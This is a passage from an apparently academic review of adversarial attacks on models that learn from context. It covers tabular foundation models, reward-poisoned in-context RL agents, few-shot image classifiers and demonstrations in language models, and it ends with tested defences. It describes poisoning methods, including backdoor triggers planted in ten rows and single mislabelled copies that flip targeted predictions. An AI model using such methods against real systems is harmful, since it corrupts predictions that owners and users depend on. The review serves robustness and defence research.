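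### Query attacks on tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models apply the same design to practical data. The best known, TabPFN and TabICL, are transformers trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. Given a new table, they take the labelled rows as context and classify the unlabelled rows in one forward pass.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used a query attack, which changes the unlabelled rows and leaves the context clean. In the earlier notation, ψ stays constant, so the results are not direct evidence about the adaptation step.

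Djilani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model and its context, and who changes a row's values within a budget while respecting the rules of the dataset (a salary can't be negative, for example). Their attack, CAA, starts with a form of projected gradient descent that penalises and repairs impossible rows. It then runs a slower genetic search that keeps and recombines the most promising changes. They tested it on credit applications (LCLD), web addresses that may be phishing sites (URL) and the survival of intensive-care patients (WIDS).

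Their "robust accuracy", shown in the table, is the percentage of rows with a positive true label that the model still labels correctly after the attack. STG, TabTransformer, VIME, TabNet and RLN are neural networks designed for tables, while random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

| Model | LCLD, clean | LCLD, attacked | URL, attacked | WIDS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 63.6 |
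| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 60.9 |

In their introduction, Djilani and colleagues compare TabPFNv2 (8.5%, though the table gives 9.0%) and TabICL (10.2%) with the most robust specialized model, STG (52.6%). STG is the exception, so the comparison makes the foundation models look unusually fragile. On the credit data, XGBoost did about as well as the foundation models, and four of the specialized networks did worse. On the other two datasets, the foundation models were again in the middle or slightly below it.

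The experiments also show that a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is. On the URL data, gradient search alone reduced TabICL's robust accuracy from 96.7% to 82.9%, but adding the genetic search reduced it to 20.2%.

In one test, Djilani and colleagues varied the input to the adaptation step, repeating the query attack with contexts of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 clean rows. Context size usually made little difference, but on the credit data a larger context made TabPFNv2 considerably easier to fool. Adding clean examples therefore doesn't reliably protect against query attacks, even though it dilutes a fixed number of false examples.

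### Corrupting the rows that the model learns from

Getting evidence about the adaptation step itself requires corrupting the context. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, after working out roughly how each model turns its context into a prediction.

TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote. In one late layer, the query puts most of its attention on a handful of context rows, and the labels of those rows largely determine the prediction. Using this vote alone gives 80.4% accuracy over 49 datasets, compared with 85.4% for the full model. TabICLv2 behaves more like a Prototypical Network. Averaging its final vectors for each class and choosing the class with the nearest average gives 85.4%, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

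Biloš and colleagues then designed corruptions to exploit these mechanisms. In "hub poison", they flip the labels of the context rows that lie closest, on average, to their neighbours. These rows are in dense parts of the data, where they can influence the votes for many queries. The next table compares the mean accuracy, in per cent, of TabPFNv2 and XGBoost over the 49 datasets, with ten random splits of each. XGBoost is trained from scratch each time on the same corrupted rows that TabPFNv2 receives as context.

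| Condition | Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| Noise padding | Adds 50% more rows of random values | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Hub poison | Flips labels in crowded regions | 82.8 | 78.2 |
| Centroid injection | Adds a mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Boundary poison | Flips labels near the class boundary | 84.3 | 81.9 |

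Hub poisoning lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and XGBoost's by 4.6. TabPFNv2 on poisoned data was still as accurate as XGBoost on clean data. This is evidence against the idea that learning the adaptation step makes a model especially sensitive to false labels, because one would then expect TabPFNv2 to lose more accuracy than XGBoost.

Biloš and colleagues draw a different conclusion from a smaller set of 24 datasets, on which they also tested a conventional neural network tuned for each dataset. Under hub poison, XGBoost lost 4.8 points, TabPFNv2 3.9, TabICLv2 3.3 and the neural network 2.8. They argue that the foundation models lost more than the neural network because of the way these models form predictions. But the confidence intervals overlap, and XGBoost, which doesn't form predictions that way, lost the most.

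The result may also understate how vulnerable the models are. It measures average accuracy, so a small drop could hide severe damage to a few chosen predictions. More importantly, the hub rule depends only on distances between rows, and nobody optimized it through any of the models. In the image experiments, random changes barely affected MAML, while optimized changes within the same budget removed most of its accuracy. A model that withstands a fixed corruption can therefore still be vulnerable to a much more damaging one of the same size.

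Biloš and colleagues ran one gradient-based attack on the context. They moved context rows only in directions that ridge regression ignores, for 200 steps and within a small budget. TabPFNv2 lost 4.7 points on average, while ridge regression lost nothing, as the design guarantees. The test therefore can't show that TabPFNv2 is unusually weak, since any model that uses those directions might do worse. It also excluded 20 datasets that had too few such directions.

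The natural-image results left open how much harm an attacker can do by choosing only a fifth of the genuine examples. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this. The experiment asked TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL to detect attacks in network traffic, with 2,000 labelled records as context. Up to 20% of the context was filled with real, correctly labelled rows that lie unusually close to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically. However, the selection again followed a fixed rule instead of a search, and a context of 2,000 rows leaves far more examples the attacker did not choose than a context of one image per class.

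False labels did more harm, though the effect was sometimes small. With 20% of the malicious rows relabelled as harmless, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%, with large differences between trials. A planted trigger needed far fewer altered rows. Nassiri and colleagues set a few features to an extreme value (ten standard deviations) in ten of the 2,000 rows and labelled those rows harmless. When malicious test rows carried the same values, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of them as harmless and TabICL 99.7%.

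Such an attacker needs to alter both the context and the later queries. Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean data, so the comparison also can't show that learning from context makes a model more vulnerable. They cite other work in which triggers planted in the training data fooled XGBoost too.

### One false copy of the target

The most effective simple attack targets one prediction and needs no access to the model. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the features of the row to be misclassified and can edit the table that supplies the context. The attacker replaces a random context row with one that has exactly the same features as the target row but the wrong label.

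The study used 30 two-class datasets, with contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. Inserting one copy with a false label flipped on average 53% of TabICLv2's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Inserting three flipped almost all. As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copy with its true label, which flipped almost none. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so an owner who monitors overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

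A plain average of class vectors would not behave like this, since one row among hundreds barely moves it. In TabICLv2, the copy mainly moves the target row's representation towards the average of the wrong class. In TabPFN-3.5, which decides by a weighted vote over the context rows, the copy receives some of the weight and also increases the target's weight on genuine rows from the wrong class. In a fixed nearest-neighbour vote, where weights depend only on distance, adding the copy would not change the other rows' weights relative to one another.

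Even so, some ordinary models are vulnerable too. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned rows. The false copies flipped a random forest's predictions almost every time. They flipped the predictions of CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, about as often as those of the foundation models, but hardly affected logistic regression.

The random forest's result follows if its trees grow until each leaf contains a single class, as they do in the standard method. Each tree trains on a random resample that includes any given row about 63% of the time. A tree trained on the false copy will put the target in the same leaf and give it the wrong label, so most trees mislabel the target and the forest's vote flips. Logistic regression has only one coefficient per feature to adjust, and a single row among hundreds can't move its boundary far.

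Alparslan concludes that the foundation models make sound inferences from forged evidence. This is plausible, because a correct Bayesian calculation can also switch to the wrong label after one false copy. Suppose the rest of the table makes the true label 90% likely, and 5% of recorded labels are errors. A copy with the wrong label is then 19 times as likely if that label is correct as if it is an error. The odds fall from 9:1 in favour of the true label to 9:19, so the wrong label becomes 68% likely. Among the few targets whose predictions did not flip after five false copies, most already had a genuine duplicate in the context, as expected if the predictions reflected the balance of evidence.

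But the calculation holds only if identical rows nearly always share a label. Two borrowers with the same recorded details might differ in whether they repay, in which case a copy of one is weak evidence about the other. Alparslan did not compare the models with an exact posterior, so the experiment doesn't show whether they gave the false copy the right weight.

The clearest difference from ordinary poisoning is timing. A false row affects a trained model only after the owner retrains it, whereas a foundation model uses the row at its next prediction, and the attacker can then delete the row. Nearest-neighbour classification gives the attacker the same advantage because it also adapts at prediction time, even though it has no learned adaptation step.

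### Poisoned rewards

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) trains on many tasks to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In a new task, it starts with an empty history and improves as the history grows, while its weights stay fixed. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested what happens when an attacker falsifies some of the rewards in that history.

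The simplest task is a five-armed bandit, in which the agent makes 500 choices among five options whose unknown average payoffs lie between 0 and 1. On each step there is a 40% chance that the agent sees a false reward, equal to the true one plus a number φ(i) that the attacker has assigned to option i. A penalty keeps the length of the vector φ close to a budget of 3. The attacker learns φ by trial and error to minimize the agent's true rewards.

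An attacker who uses the whole budget on the best option can lower its apparent average by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which makes it look worse than every other option. Using the median instead of the average would protect the agent only partly. If the attacker pushes two in five of an option's rewards far down, the median of the rewards the agent sees for it falls about 0.29 below its true average at the noise level in these tasks, which is enough to make the best option look worse than a close second.

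Regret, the usual measure of performance in bandits, is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Choosing at random in these tasks would give an average regret of about 167. The table below compares DPT with hand-designed methods, each under an attack trained against it. Thompson sampling picks options in proportion to the probability that they are best. LinUCB is designed for linear bandits, where an option's average reward is a linear function of its features. Darkroom2 is a small grid where the agent must find hidden goals, and natural policy gradient is a conventional reinforcement learning method.

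| Task and measure | Method | No attack | Random attack | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, regret | DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| | Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Linear bandit, regret | DPT | 3.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| | LinUCB | 3.5 | 5.2 | 35.2 |
| Darkroom2, reward | DPT | 306.8 | 266.2 | 143.5 |
| | Natural policy gradient | 241.7 | 235.3 | 228.9 |

In the simple bandit, DPT withstood the attack better than Thompson sampling. It also beat a method designed to handle corrupted rewards by discarding the most extreme values. That method had a regret of 82.5 under its own attacker. In the linear bandit, DPT's regret was about twice LinUCB's, although the two had done equally well without an attack. In Darkroom2, DPT lost more than half its reward, while natural policy gradient lost about 5%. That comparison is uneven because natural policy gradient had 100 episodes to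 learn each task and DPT had to adapt within one.

Within the same study, learning the adaptation step made the agent more robust in one setting and less robust in another. The regret figures are not true worst cases. Thompson sampling, for example, had higher regret (106.3) against an attack trained on a different agent than against the attack trained on Thompson sampling.

DPT lost its advantage in the simple bandit when Sasnauskas and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the agent's past actions. Against adaptive attackers aimed at other agents, DPT's average regret was 82 in one case and 98 in the other, compared with 104 and 90 for Thompson sampling. The margins of error were around 20 or more.

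### Altered demonstrations in language models

Users often give a language model a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before asking a question. An attacker who can alter the demonstrations can sometimes change the answer. Anwar and colleagues describe earlier white-box attacks that add optimized text to the demonstrations to force a chosen output, and others meant only to lower the model's overall accuracy.

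How a system chooses its demonstrations also affects its robustness. Djilani and colleagues summarise work in which retrieving relevant examples for each question made systems more robust to small changes in the question, but could make them more vulnerable to changes in the demonstrations. This may be because retrieved examples closely resemble the question and so influence the answer more. Outsiders can exploit this dependence. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that an attacker can easily poison the context of an agent that draws on external tools or retrieved documents.

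These findings are harder to connect to a learned adaptation step than the results on regression or tables, because the prompt contains instructions as well as examples and the model also uses facts from its training. Altered text might work as a misleading example, as an instruction or as a distraction from those facts. Li and colleagues' prompts about Rafael Nadal, for instance, contain only true statements and no worked examples, yet they changed GPT-2's answer.

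## Whether an attack made on one model works on another

An attacker who can't see the weights of a private service has to build the attack on a surrogate model. This often works for ordinary adversarial examples. But adversarial support poisoning (ASP) lost most of its effect when Oldewage and colleagues changed only the image network, though they had expected support attacks to transfer well too. They concluded that ASP transfers too poorly to use in practice.

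Query attacks on tabular data can transfer between models that learn in very different ways. Djilani and colleagues computed adversarial query rows on the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and these rows also fooled random forests and XGBoost and, to a lesser extent, neural networks designed for tables. The foundation models are convenient surrogates because an attacker needs little data and doesn't have to train anything.

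### Changing only the image network

For their first transfer tests, Oldewage and colleagues used the model they call Simple CNAPs as the surrogate, which had a ResNet18 image network (network A) with FiLM layers. They tried the poisoned support sets on two targets. One was network A with its FiLM layers switched off, and the other was network B, a second ResNet18 without FiLM layers that they had trained on the same data in a similar way. All three models classify by distance to class means, so the surrogate was about as similar to the targets as an attacker could expect.

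ASP reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy on the surrogate model to below 4% in all three tested settings. The table shows the target models' percentage accuracy under the same attacks.

| Images changed | Budget ε | Target | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | A, no FiLM | 48.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| All | 1.0 | B | 38.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| All | 0.3 | A, no FiLM | 50.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| All | 0.3 | B | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
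| Half | 0.3 | A, no FiLM | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Half | 0.3 | B | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

When the attacker controls every support image, both attacks transfer well. When half the images stay clean, ASP still reduces accuracy by a relative 93% on the surrogate, but by only 28% on network B. The swap attack does about as well as ASP on network B and better than ASP on network A without FiLM.

These conditions favor the attacker. A budget of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 brightness levels out of 255, six times the budget of 0.05 in the main white-box experiment. Changes this large would probably be obvious in many photographs, though Oldewage and colleagues describe them as mostly imperceptible. They report no transfer results for the smaller budget.

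### Clean examples weaken a transferred attack

The earlier example with class means on a line suggests why the clean half matters so much. Class A is at 0, class B is at 4, and the attacker can move any example up to 5 towards the other class. Suppose the same pixel changes move each example only half as far in the target's embedding, by 2.5 instead of 5.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target |
|---|---|---|
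| Change all support examples | Means 5 and −1, accuracy 0% | Means 2.5 and 1.5, accuracy 0% |
| Change half of them | Means 2.5 and 1.5, accuracy 0% | Means 1.25 and 2.75, accuracy 100% |
| Change one query from A | Query at 5, wrong | Query at 2.5, wrong |

The altered query only has to cross the midpoint at 2, and it does so on both models. An altered support example has to shift an average that also includes clean examples, so a loss of strength that still lets a query attack succeed can make a support attack fail completely. This fits the results in the previous table and involves no learned adaptation step.

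It doesn't explain why ASP loses its lead over the swap attack. ASP's changes must lose more of their strength on the target than the swap attack's do. This may be because a query attack makes a picture of a cat look more like a dog in ways that many networks recognise, while ASP finds combinations of changes that mainly affect the surrogate.

### The swap attack's odd results on ImageNet

In the ImageNet tests, Oldewage and colleagues reversed the roles and used network A without FiLM as the surrogate. The table again gives percentage accuracy. Its last column gives results for "hot start", one of their attempts to improve transfer.

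| Budget ε | Model | Clean | ASP | Swap | Hot start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Surrogate (A, no FiLM) | 52.1 | 20.1 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | A with FiLM | 55.8 | 31.5 | 28.7 | 35.2 |
| 0.3 | B | 43.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate (A, no FiLM) | 54.1 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | A with FiLM | 58.1 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | B | 45.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

The swap attack does more harm than ASP to both targets at both budgets, by 3 to 6 points, which exceeds the stated margins of error. But it also harms the targets far more than the surrogate, although an attack normally works best on the model it was computed on. At the larger budget, the surrogate loses 5.8 points, network B loses 11.4, and network A with FiLM loses 27.1.

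A mix-up of models could explain part of this. If the researchers actually computed the swap attack on network A with FiLM, it should affect that model most, as it did. It should also affect network A without FiLM more than network B, because the two versions of network A share most of their weights. This happened on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the attack affected network B more. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these attacks ran for 50 or 100 steps, and it doesn't give the proportion of images that the attacker changed. The swap attack's lead on ImageNet is therefore less certain than the small margins of error suggest.

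The ASP results are easier to interpret because neither the surrogate nor network B has a learned adaptation network. Both compute class means from fixed features. At the smaller budget, the surrogate lost 38.1 points under ASP, while network B lost only 3.9. Differences between features can therefore prevent transfer even when the adaptation rule is the same.

### Four attempts to improve transfer

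Oldewage and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor transfer. One is mismatch, where the target arranges images differently from the surrogate and so draws different boundaries between classes. The other is overfitting, where the attack relies on details of the surrogate or the support set. They tried four changes to the attack.

The first was relabelling, which addresses mismatch. The attacker obtains the target's predicted labels for the support images and gives the surrogate those labels instead of the true ones, so that the surrogate classifies the images more as the target does. The attacker needs some of the target's predictions, but not its weights.

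With half the CIFAR-100 support set poisoned, ASP reduced network B's accuracy to 28.9% without relabelling and 19.2% with it. Relabelling doubled the relative drop from 28% to 56%, so mismatch seems to account for much of the lost strength. But relabelling strengthened the swap attack almost as much, lowering accuracy from 29.9% to 21.4%, so mismatch of this kind can't be the main reason ASP lost its lead.

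Oldewage and colleagues say that ASP was still not significantly better than the swap attack. However, their 95% confidence intervals are 18.0% to 20.4% for ASP and 20.5% to 22.3% for swap. These do not quite overlap, which normally indicates a significant difference. Even so, a lead of two points would hardly justify the extra computation.

The second change, hot start, tested whether a different starting point would help ASP transfer. It spends half the steps on a query attack and then continues with ASP from the resulting images. If the swap attack finds changes that transfer better, starting near them might help. Hot start did worse than ordinary ASP on network A with FiLM and no better on network B. The later ASP steps may undo whatever made the first changes transfer. Half the usual number of steps may also have been too few for a strong query attack.

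The third change was meant to reduce overfitting to the clean support images, which ASP normally keeps fixed. Oldewage and colleagues varied these images during the search. With half the support set poisoned, this version of ASP reduced network B's accuracy from 41.3% to 30.0%, about the same relative drop as before. Overfitting to particular clean images is therefore unlikely to be the main problem in that setting.

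They also tried shuffling with only a fifth of the images poisoned. ASP then reduced network B's accuracy from 55.1% to 51.7%, while the swap attack reduced it to 48.4%. Of the transfer tests, this one is closest to the main white-box experiment in the proportion of images changed, and ASP did very little harm despite the larger budget. There is no matching result without shuffling, so we can't tell whether shuffling helped or hurt.

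Further evidence suggests that a poisoned set need not depend much on the images around it. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) tests transfer between tasks on the same model. The attacker reuses the poisoned support images of one class alongside randomly drawn other classes and new queries. The attack success rate remained very high, though it fell when the support images of the attacked class also changed. The attacker controls the class's whole support set, so no clean images of that class dilute the attack.

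The fourth change was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network so that a search can't depend on any one of them. Oldewage and colleagues applied it to the surrogate's FiLM parameters in three ways. The table shows the results with half the support set poisoned.

| Dropout on the surrogate | Surrogate, clean | Network B, clean | Network B, ASP | Network B, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
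| Whole blocks (1%) | 44.6 | 42.3 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Single layers (2%) | 44.5 | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.5 |
| Gaussian noise (0.5%) | 47.4 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 29.9 |

The confidence intervals for the last two rows don't overlap, so ASP may have gained a lead of three or four points over swap, although Oldewage and colleagues again call the differences insignificant. With several comparisons and such small gaps, one or two of them could be due to chance.

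The test provides little evidence about overfitting to the surrogate in general, because dropping FiLM parameters produces variations on network A, whereas network B has different weights throughout. The stated dropout rates are also puzzling. A 1% chance of disabling each of a ResNet18's eight blocks would leave about 92% of forward passes unchanged, so it could hardly lower the surrogate's clean accuracy by 11 points.

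### Attacks between transformers

Anwar and colleagues studied whether transformers learn by the same rule by testing whether an attack on one works on another, since similar rules should fail in similar ways. They altered the features of three of the 40 examples in a regression context to make one GPT-2-style model return a chosen value, y_bad. They then gave the altered context to another model and measured how far its answer was from y_bad.

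The attacks transferred well between two models with three or six layers that differed only in their random seed. Transfer got progressively worse as the models got deeper, even though the two models still had the same architecture and training procedure. Attacks that changed seven labels showed a similar pattern. When the models differed in depth, attacks transferred fairly well among small and medium models but poorly between large models and the rest.

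The trend with depth isn't fully consistent. Anwar and colleagues note that their 16-layer models always behaved anomalously, and that those with two or 12 layers sometimes did. They also tested only one randomly chosen source model and target model for each pair of depths.

Two models can respond differently to an attack even if they make identical predictions on clean data. Since 20 of the 40 examples are enough to determine the correct weights, one rule could fit only the first 20 and another only the last 20. Both would predict perfectly on clean contexts, but changing the fifth example would affect only the first rule. Both rules have the same training loss, so the random seed might determine which one a model learns. Real transformers may not follow rules this simple, but they too can make the same predictions on clean data while relying on different examples.

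### Wrong answers and chosen answers

Anwar and colleagues test targeted transfer, which succeeds only if the second model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Oldewage and colleagues test untargeted transfer, where any loss of accuracy counts as success. Targeted transfer is harder. If the true answer is 2 and the attacker wants 10, a model that returns 6 is badly wrong, but the targeted attack has still failed.

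Anwar and colleagues tested attacks built from the formulas in Theorem 4.1, which give an attacker full control of a one-layer linear transformer. Although the formulas describe an idealised training process, the attacks also controlled linear transformers trained in the ordinary way. On the same contexts, GPT-2-style models of every tested depth became much less accurate but did not return the value the attacker had chosen. A linear surrogate was therefore enough to spoil these models' predictions, but not to force a particular answer.

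The tests between models trained with different random seeds measured only targeted error, which is how far the predictions were from the attacker's target. Among the larger models, an attack made on one gave poor control over another, but the predictions may still have been far from the truth. A developer who retrained a model with a secret seed could not safely assume that its predictions would stay accurate under attack.

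To compare least squares with transformers, Anwar and colleagues used a third measure, the squared difference between their predictions on the same altered context. This difference grew as y_bad moved further from the true answer. When attacks changed features, the difference was much larger for attacks computed on transformers than for those computed on least squares, so attacks transferred better from least squares to transformers than in the other direction. When attacks changed labels, this asymmetry appeared only with the 12- and 16-layer models.

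Anwar and colleagues take the asymmetry as a sign that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. That may be right, but the two attacks also used different search settings. The feature attack on transformers used a learning rate of 1 for 100 steps, while the one on least squares used 0.01 for 1,000 steps. With gradients of similar size, the first could move an example ten times as far. The attacks on least squares may therefore have produced less extreme contexts, on which any two sensible methods would agree more closely.

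### Posterior estimators fail on different observations

A similar pattern appears in neural posterior estimation, although the evidence is less direct. Gloeckler and colleagues trained several kinds of density estimator, from simple Gaussians to normalizing flows, on the same epidemic simulator. They attacked each estimator, found the observations where the attack did the most damage, and examined the parameters that had generated them. These parameters differed considerably between estimators, with more overlap between similar ones, such as the two Gaussian types. Overall, the estimators were about equally fragile.

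They conclude that the attacks target the specific network. But the comparison shows where each network is most vulnerable, not whether an attack transfers. An altered observation that does the most damage to one network could still do a lot of damage to another. A direct test would compute the change on one network, apply it to another, and compare its effect with that of random noise of the same length.

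Some attacks should transfer between networks even if every network is nearly perfect. In the linear Gaussian task, there is one direction in which changing the input changes the exact posterior most, and every network that has learned this posterior well will be most sensitive in the same direction. An attack should be specific to one network only if it exploits that network's errors.

Another experiment by Gloeckler and colleagues suggests that a single change to the data can mislead many networks at once. They averaged the posteriors of ten flows with different starting weights, and the average was about as fragile as a single network. If all ten flows give the same posterior on clean data and an attack leaves one flow's posterior unchanged, the average still gives every parameter value at least a tenth of its original probability. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked averages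 then can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3. They report that the divergence becomes very large under large attacks on the epidemic task. If this also happened for the average, the attack must have changed the posteriors of all ten flows. Some of that change would be correct, since the exact posterior for this task also changes substantially.

### How far the poor transfer can be trusted

The three studies suggest that gradient attacks often exploit features of one trained network. In the image results, transfer also failed between models that share a fixed adaptation rule, so those results don't link the failure to learned adaptation. The regression results are stronger evidence of a link, because the transformers learned the whole procedure. But Anwar and colleagues caution that models with different seeds might implement the same algorithm with different parameters.

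The tests also cover only a few attackers. Oldewage and colleagues used two ResNet18 networks and a single surrogate for each attack. A more determined attacker could train several surrogates and look for changes that work on all of them, much as *MetaPoison* did for ordinary networks. The results for the average of ten flows suggest that such changes may exist for amortized learners, but an attacker would still have to show that they work on a network left out of the search.

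Some attacks don't need a surrogate. Alparslan's false copies, for example, worked against both foundation models and random forests. Fixed changes to the data can also harm very different models by similar amounts. Biloš and colleagues applied eight such changes to both TabPFNv2 and XGBoost, and the most harmful one lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy by 9.8 points and XGBoost's by 9.1. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't protect it against changes like these.

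## What defences have been tested, and what they cost

Secrecy doesn't stop every attack, so an owner also needs defences that work when the attacker knows the model. The owner can screen the support set before the system adapts to it, train the adaptation step on attacked tasks, penalise strong reactions to small changes during training, or alter the system's input at test time. Researchers have tried all of these, but many of the tests used altered queries or outliers rather than poisoned support sets.

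### Why a check on single images can miss a colluding set

Oldewage and colleagues expected jointly crafted images to be hard to detect. An example with class means shows why. Suppose the embedding places images of class A around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker puts all five support images at 1.5. About 13% of genuine images lie at least that far from the centre, so no single image stands out. But the average of five genuine images has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a class mean of 1.5 is more than three standard deviations from the centre.

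An owner who knew where the mean should be could easily catch this attack, but the support set is their only evidence about a new class.

Measuring each example's contribution may not reveal an attack either. If the attacker has moved all five images to 5, removing one leaves the mean at 5, so each image seems harmless. This may limit scores such as Meta-LOO, which measures each example's importance. The thesis *Advances in Meta-Learning, Robustness, and Second-Order Optimisation in Deep Learning* proposes Meta-LOO for finding noisy or out-of-distribution data, not for detecting attacks.

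### Detecting poisoned sets by filtering them

*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* proposes a check on the whole set of images for one class. Tan and colleagues extended the tests a year later. The check works as follows for a class with five support images.

1. Hold out one image at random as a test query and keep the other four as a small support set.
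2. Adapt the classifier to the four images and record its scores for the held-out image.
3. Pass the four images through a filter that removes fine detail, adapt again, and record the new scores.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists of scores.

In symbols, with r for the filter, S for the four images and q for the held-out one, the result is

U = ‖ h(r(S), q) − h(S, q) ‖₁

The owner rejects the set if U exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold using clean support sets, so that, for example, 5% of them would be rejected. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it can't work with one image per class because nothing would remain to adapt to.

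The filter is essential because poisoned images move together, as the white-box attacks showed. On *mini*ImageNet, Prototypical Networks classified the held-out image correctly 67.9% of the time when the set was clean and 99.9% when PGD had poisoned it. For the Cross-Attention Network, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 100%. A simple test of whether the images belong together would therefore score the poisoned set as more consistent than the clean one. Filtering disturbs the fine patterns that the attack relies on, and a good filter leaves the content of a clean photograph intact.

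Tan and colleagues compared five filters. One was an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It detected attacks poorly, so they trained a second autoencoder to also preserve the features that the few-shot classifier extracts from the image, and this was the best of the five. Of the other three, the median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window, bit reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, and total variation minimisation rebuilds randomly chosen pixels to make the image smoother.

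The table gives the AUROC on *mini*ImageNet. This is the probability that a random poisoned set gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PGD could change each pixel by up to 12 brightness levels out of 255. The second attack, CW-SGD, penalises the total size of the change instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

| Filter | Attack | RelationNet | Cross-Attention Network | Prototypical Networks |
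|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | PGD | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | CW-SGD | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Median | PGD | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| | CW-SGD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.945 |
| Total variation | PGD | 0.813 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
| | CW-SGD | 0.520 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
| Random noise | PGD | 0.765 | 0.657 | 0.998 |
| | CW-SGD | 0.455 | 0.007 | 0.902 |
| Bit reduction | PGD | 0.415 | 0.938 | 0.357 |
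| | CW-SGD | 0.297 | 0.999 | 0.422 |

The autoencoder and the median filter work well throughout, but the others depend heavily on the classifier and the attack. It also matters that the detector compares scores rather than labels. When Tan and colleagues instead counted how often the held-out image got the wrong label after filtering, the AUROC for the median filter on Prototypical Networks under PGD fell from 0.998 to zero. The filter probably changed the poisoned sets' scores without changing their labels. Held-out images were then almost never mislabelled in poisoned sets but often mislabelled in clean ones, so the detector ranked the clean sets as more suspicious.

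A clean set that passes the check goes to the classifier unchanged, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy on it. The defence does require training the autoencoder and running a few extra forward passes, and it raises false alarms. If one support set in 1,000 is poisoned and the threshold rejects 5% of clean ones, the owner has to look at about 50 clean sets for every poisoned set they find.

Most of the tests also assume that the attacker alters every support image of one class. When the attacker altered only one of the Cross-Attention Network's five images, detection got worse, partly because the altered image has a one in five chance of being the held-out one, which never passes through the filter. The attack also became much weaker. ASP alters the same share of images in its main experiment, but does so in every class, which might do more damage while being just as hard to detect.

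More seriously, neither study lets the attacker respond to the detector. An attacker who knows the filter could maximise the loss on the queries minus a multiple of U, and could compute the gradient of that objective because the autoencoder is a neural network. A related defence, DefenseGAN, has already failed this way. It replaces a suspicious image with the nearest image that a generative network can produce, and Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* that later attacks badly weakened it. The AUROC values are therefore good evidence that the check detects attackers who don't know about it, but weak evidence that it detects those who do.

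### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, adversarial querying, looks for parameters θ that minimise

E[ max over δ of L( f(x* + δ, g_θ(D_S)), y* ) ], with no pixel changed by more than ε

In each training episode, the system adapts to a clean support set. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then perturbs the queries to raise the loss, and the developers update the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed queries, backpropagating through the adaptation step. This method works with any learner that trains on episodes.

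The table gives percentage accuracy on 5-shot *mini*ImageNet tasks. The attack is 20 steps of PGD on the queries, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Without the defence, all three learners scored 0% under attack.

| Learner | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial querying | Attacked, adversarial querying | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 70.2 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 1.4 times |
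| R2D2 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 31.5 | 2.7 times |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 78.1 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 4.7 times |

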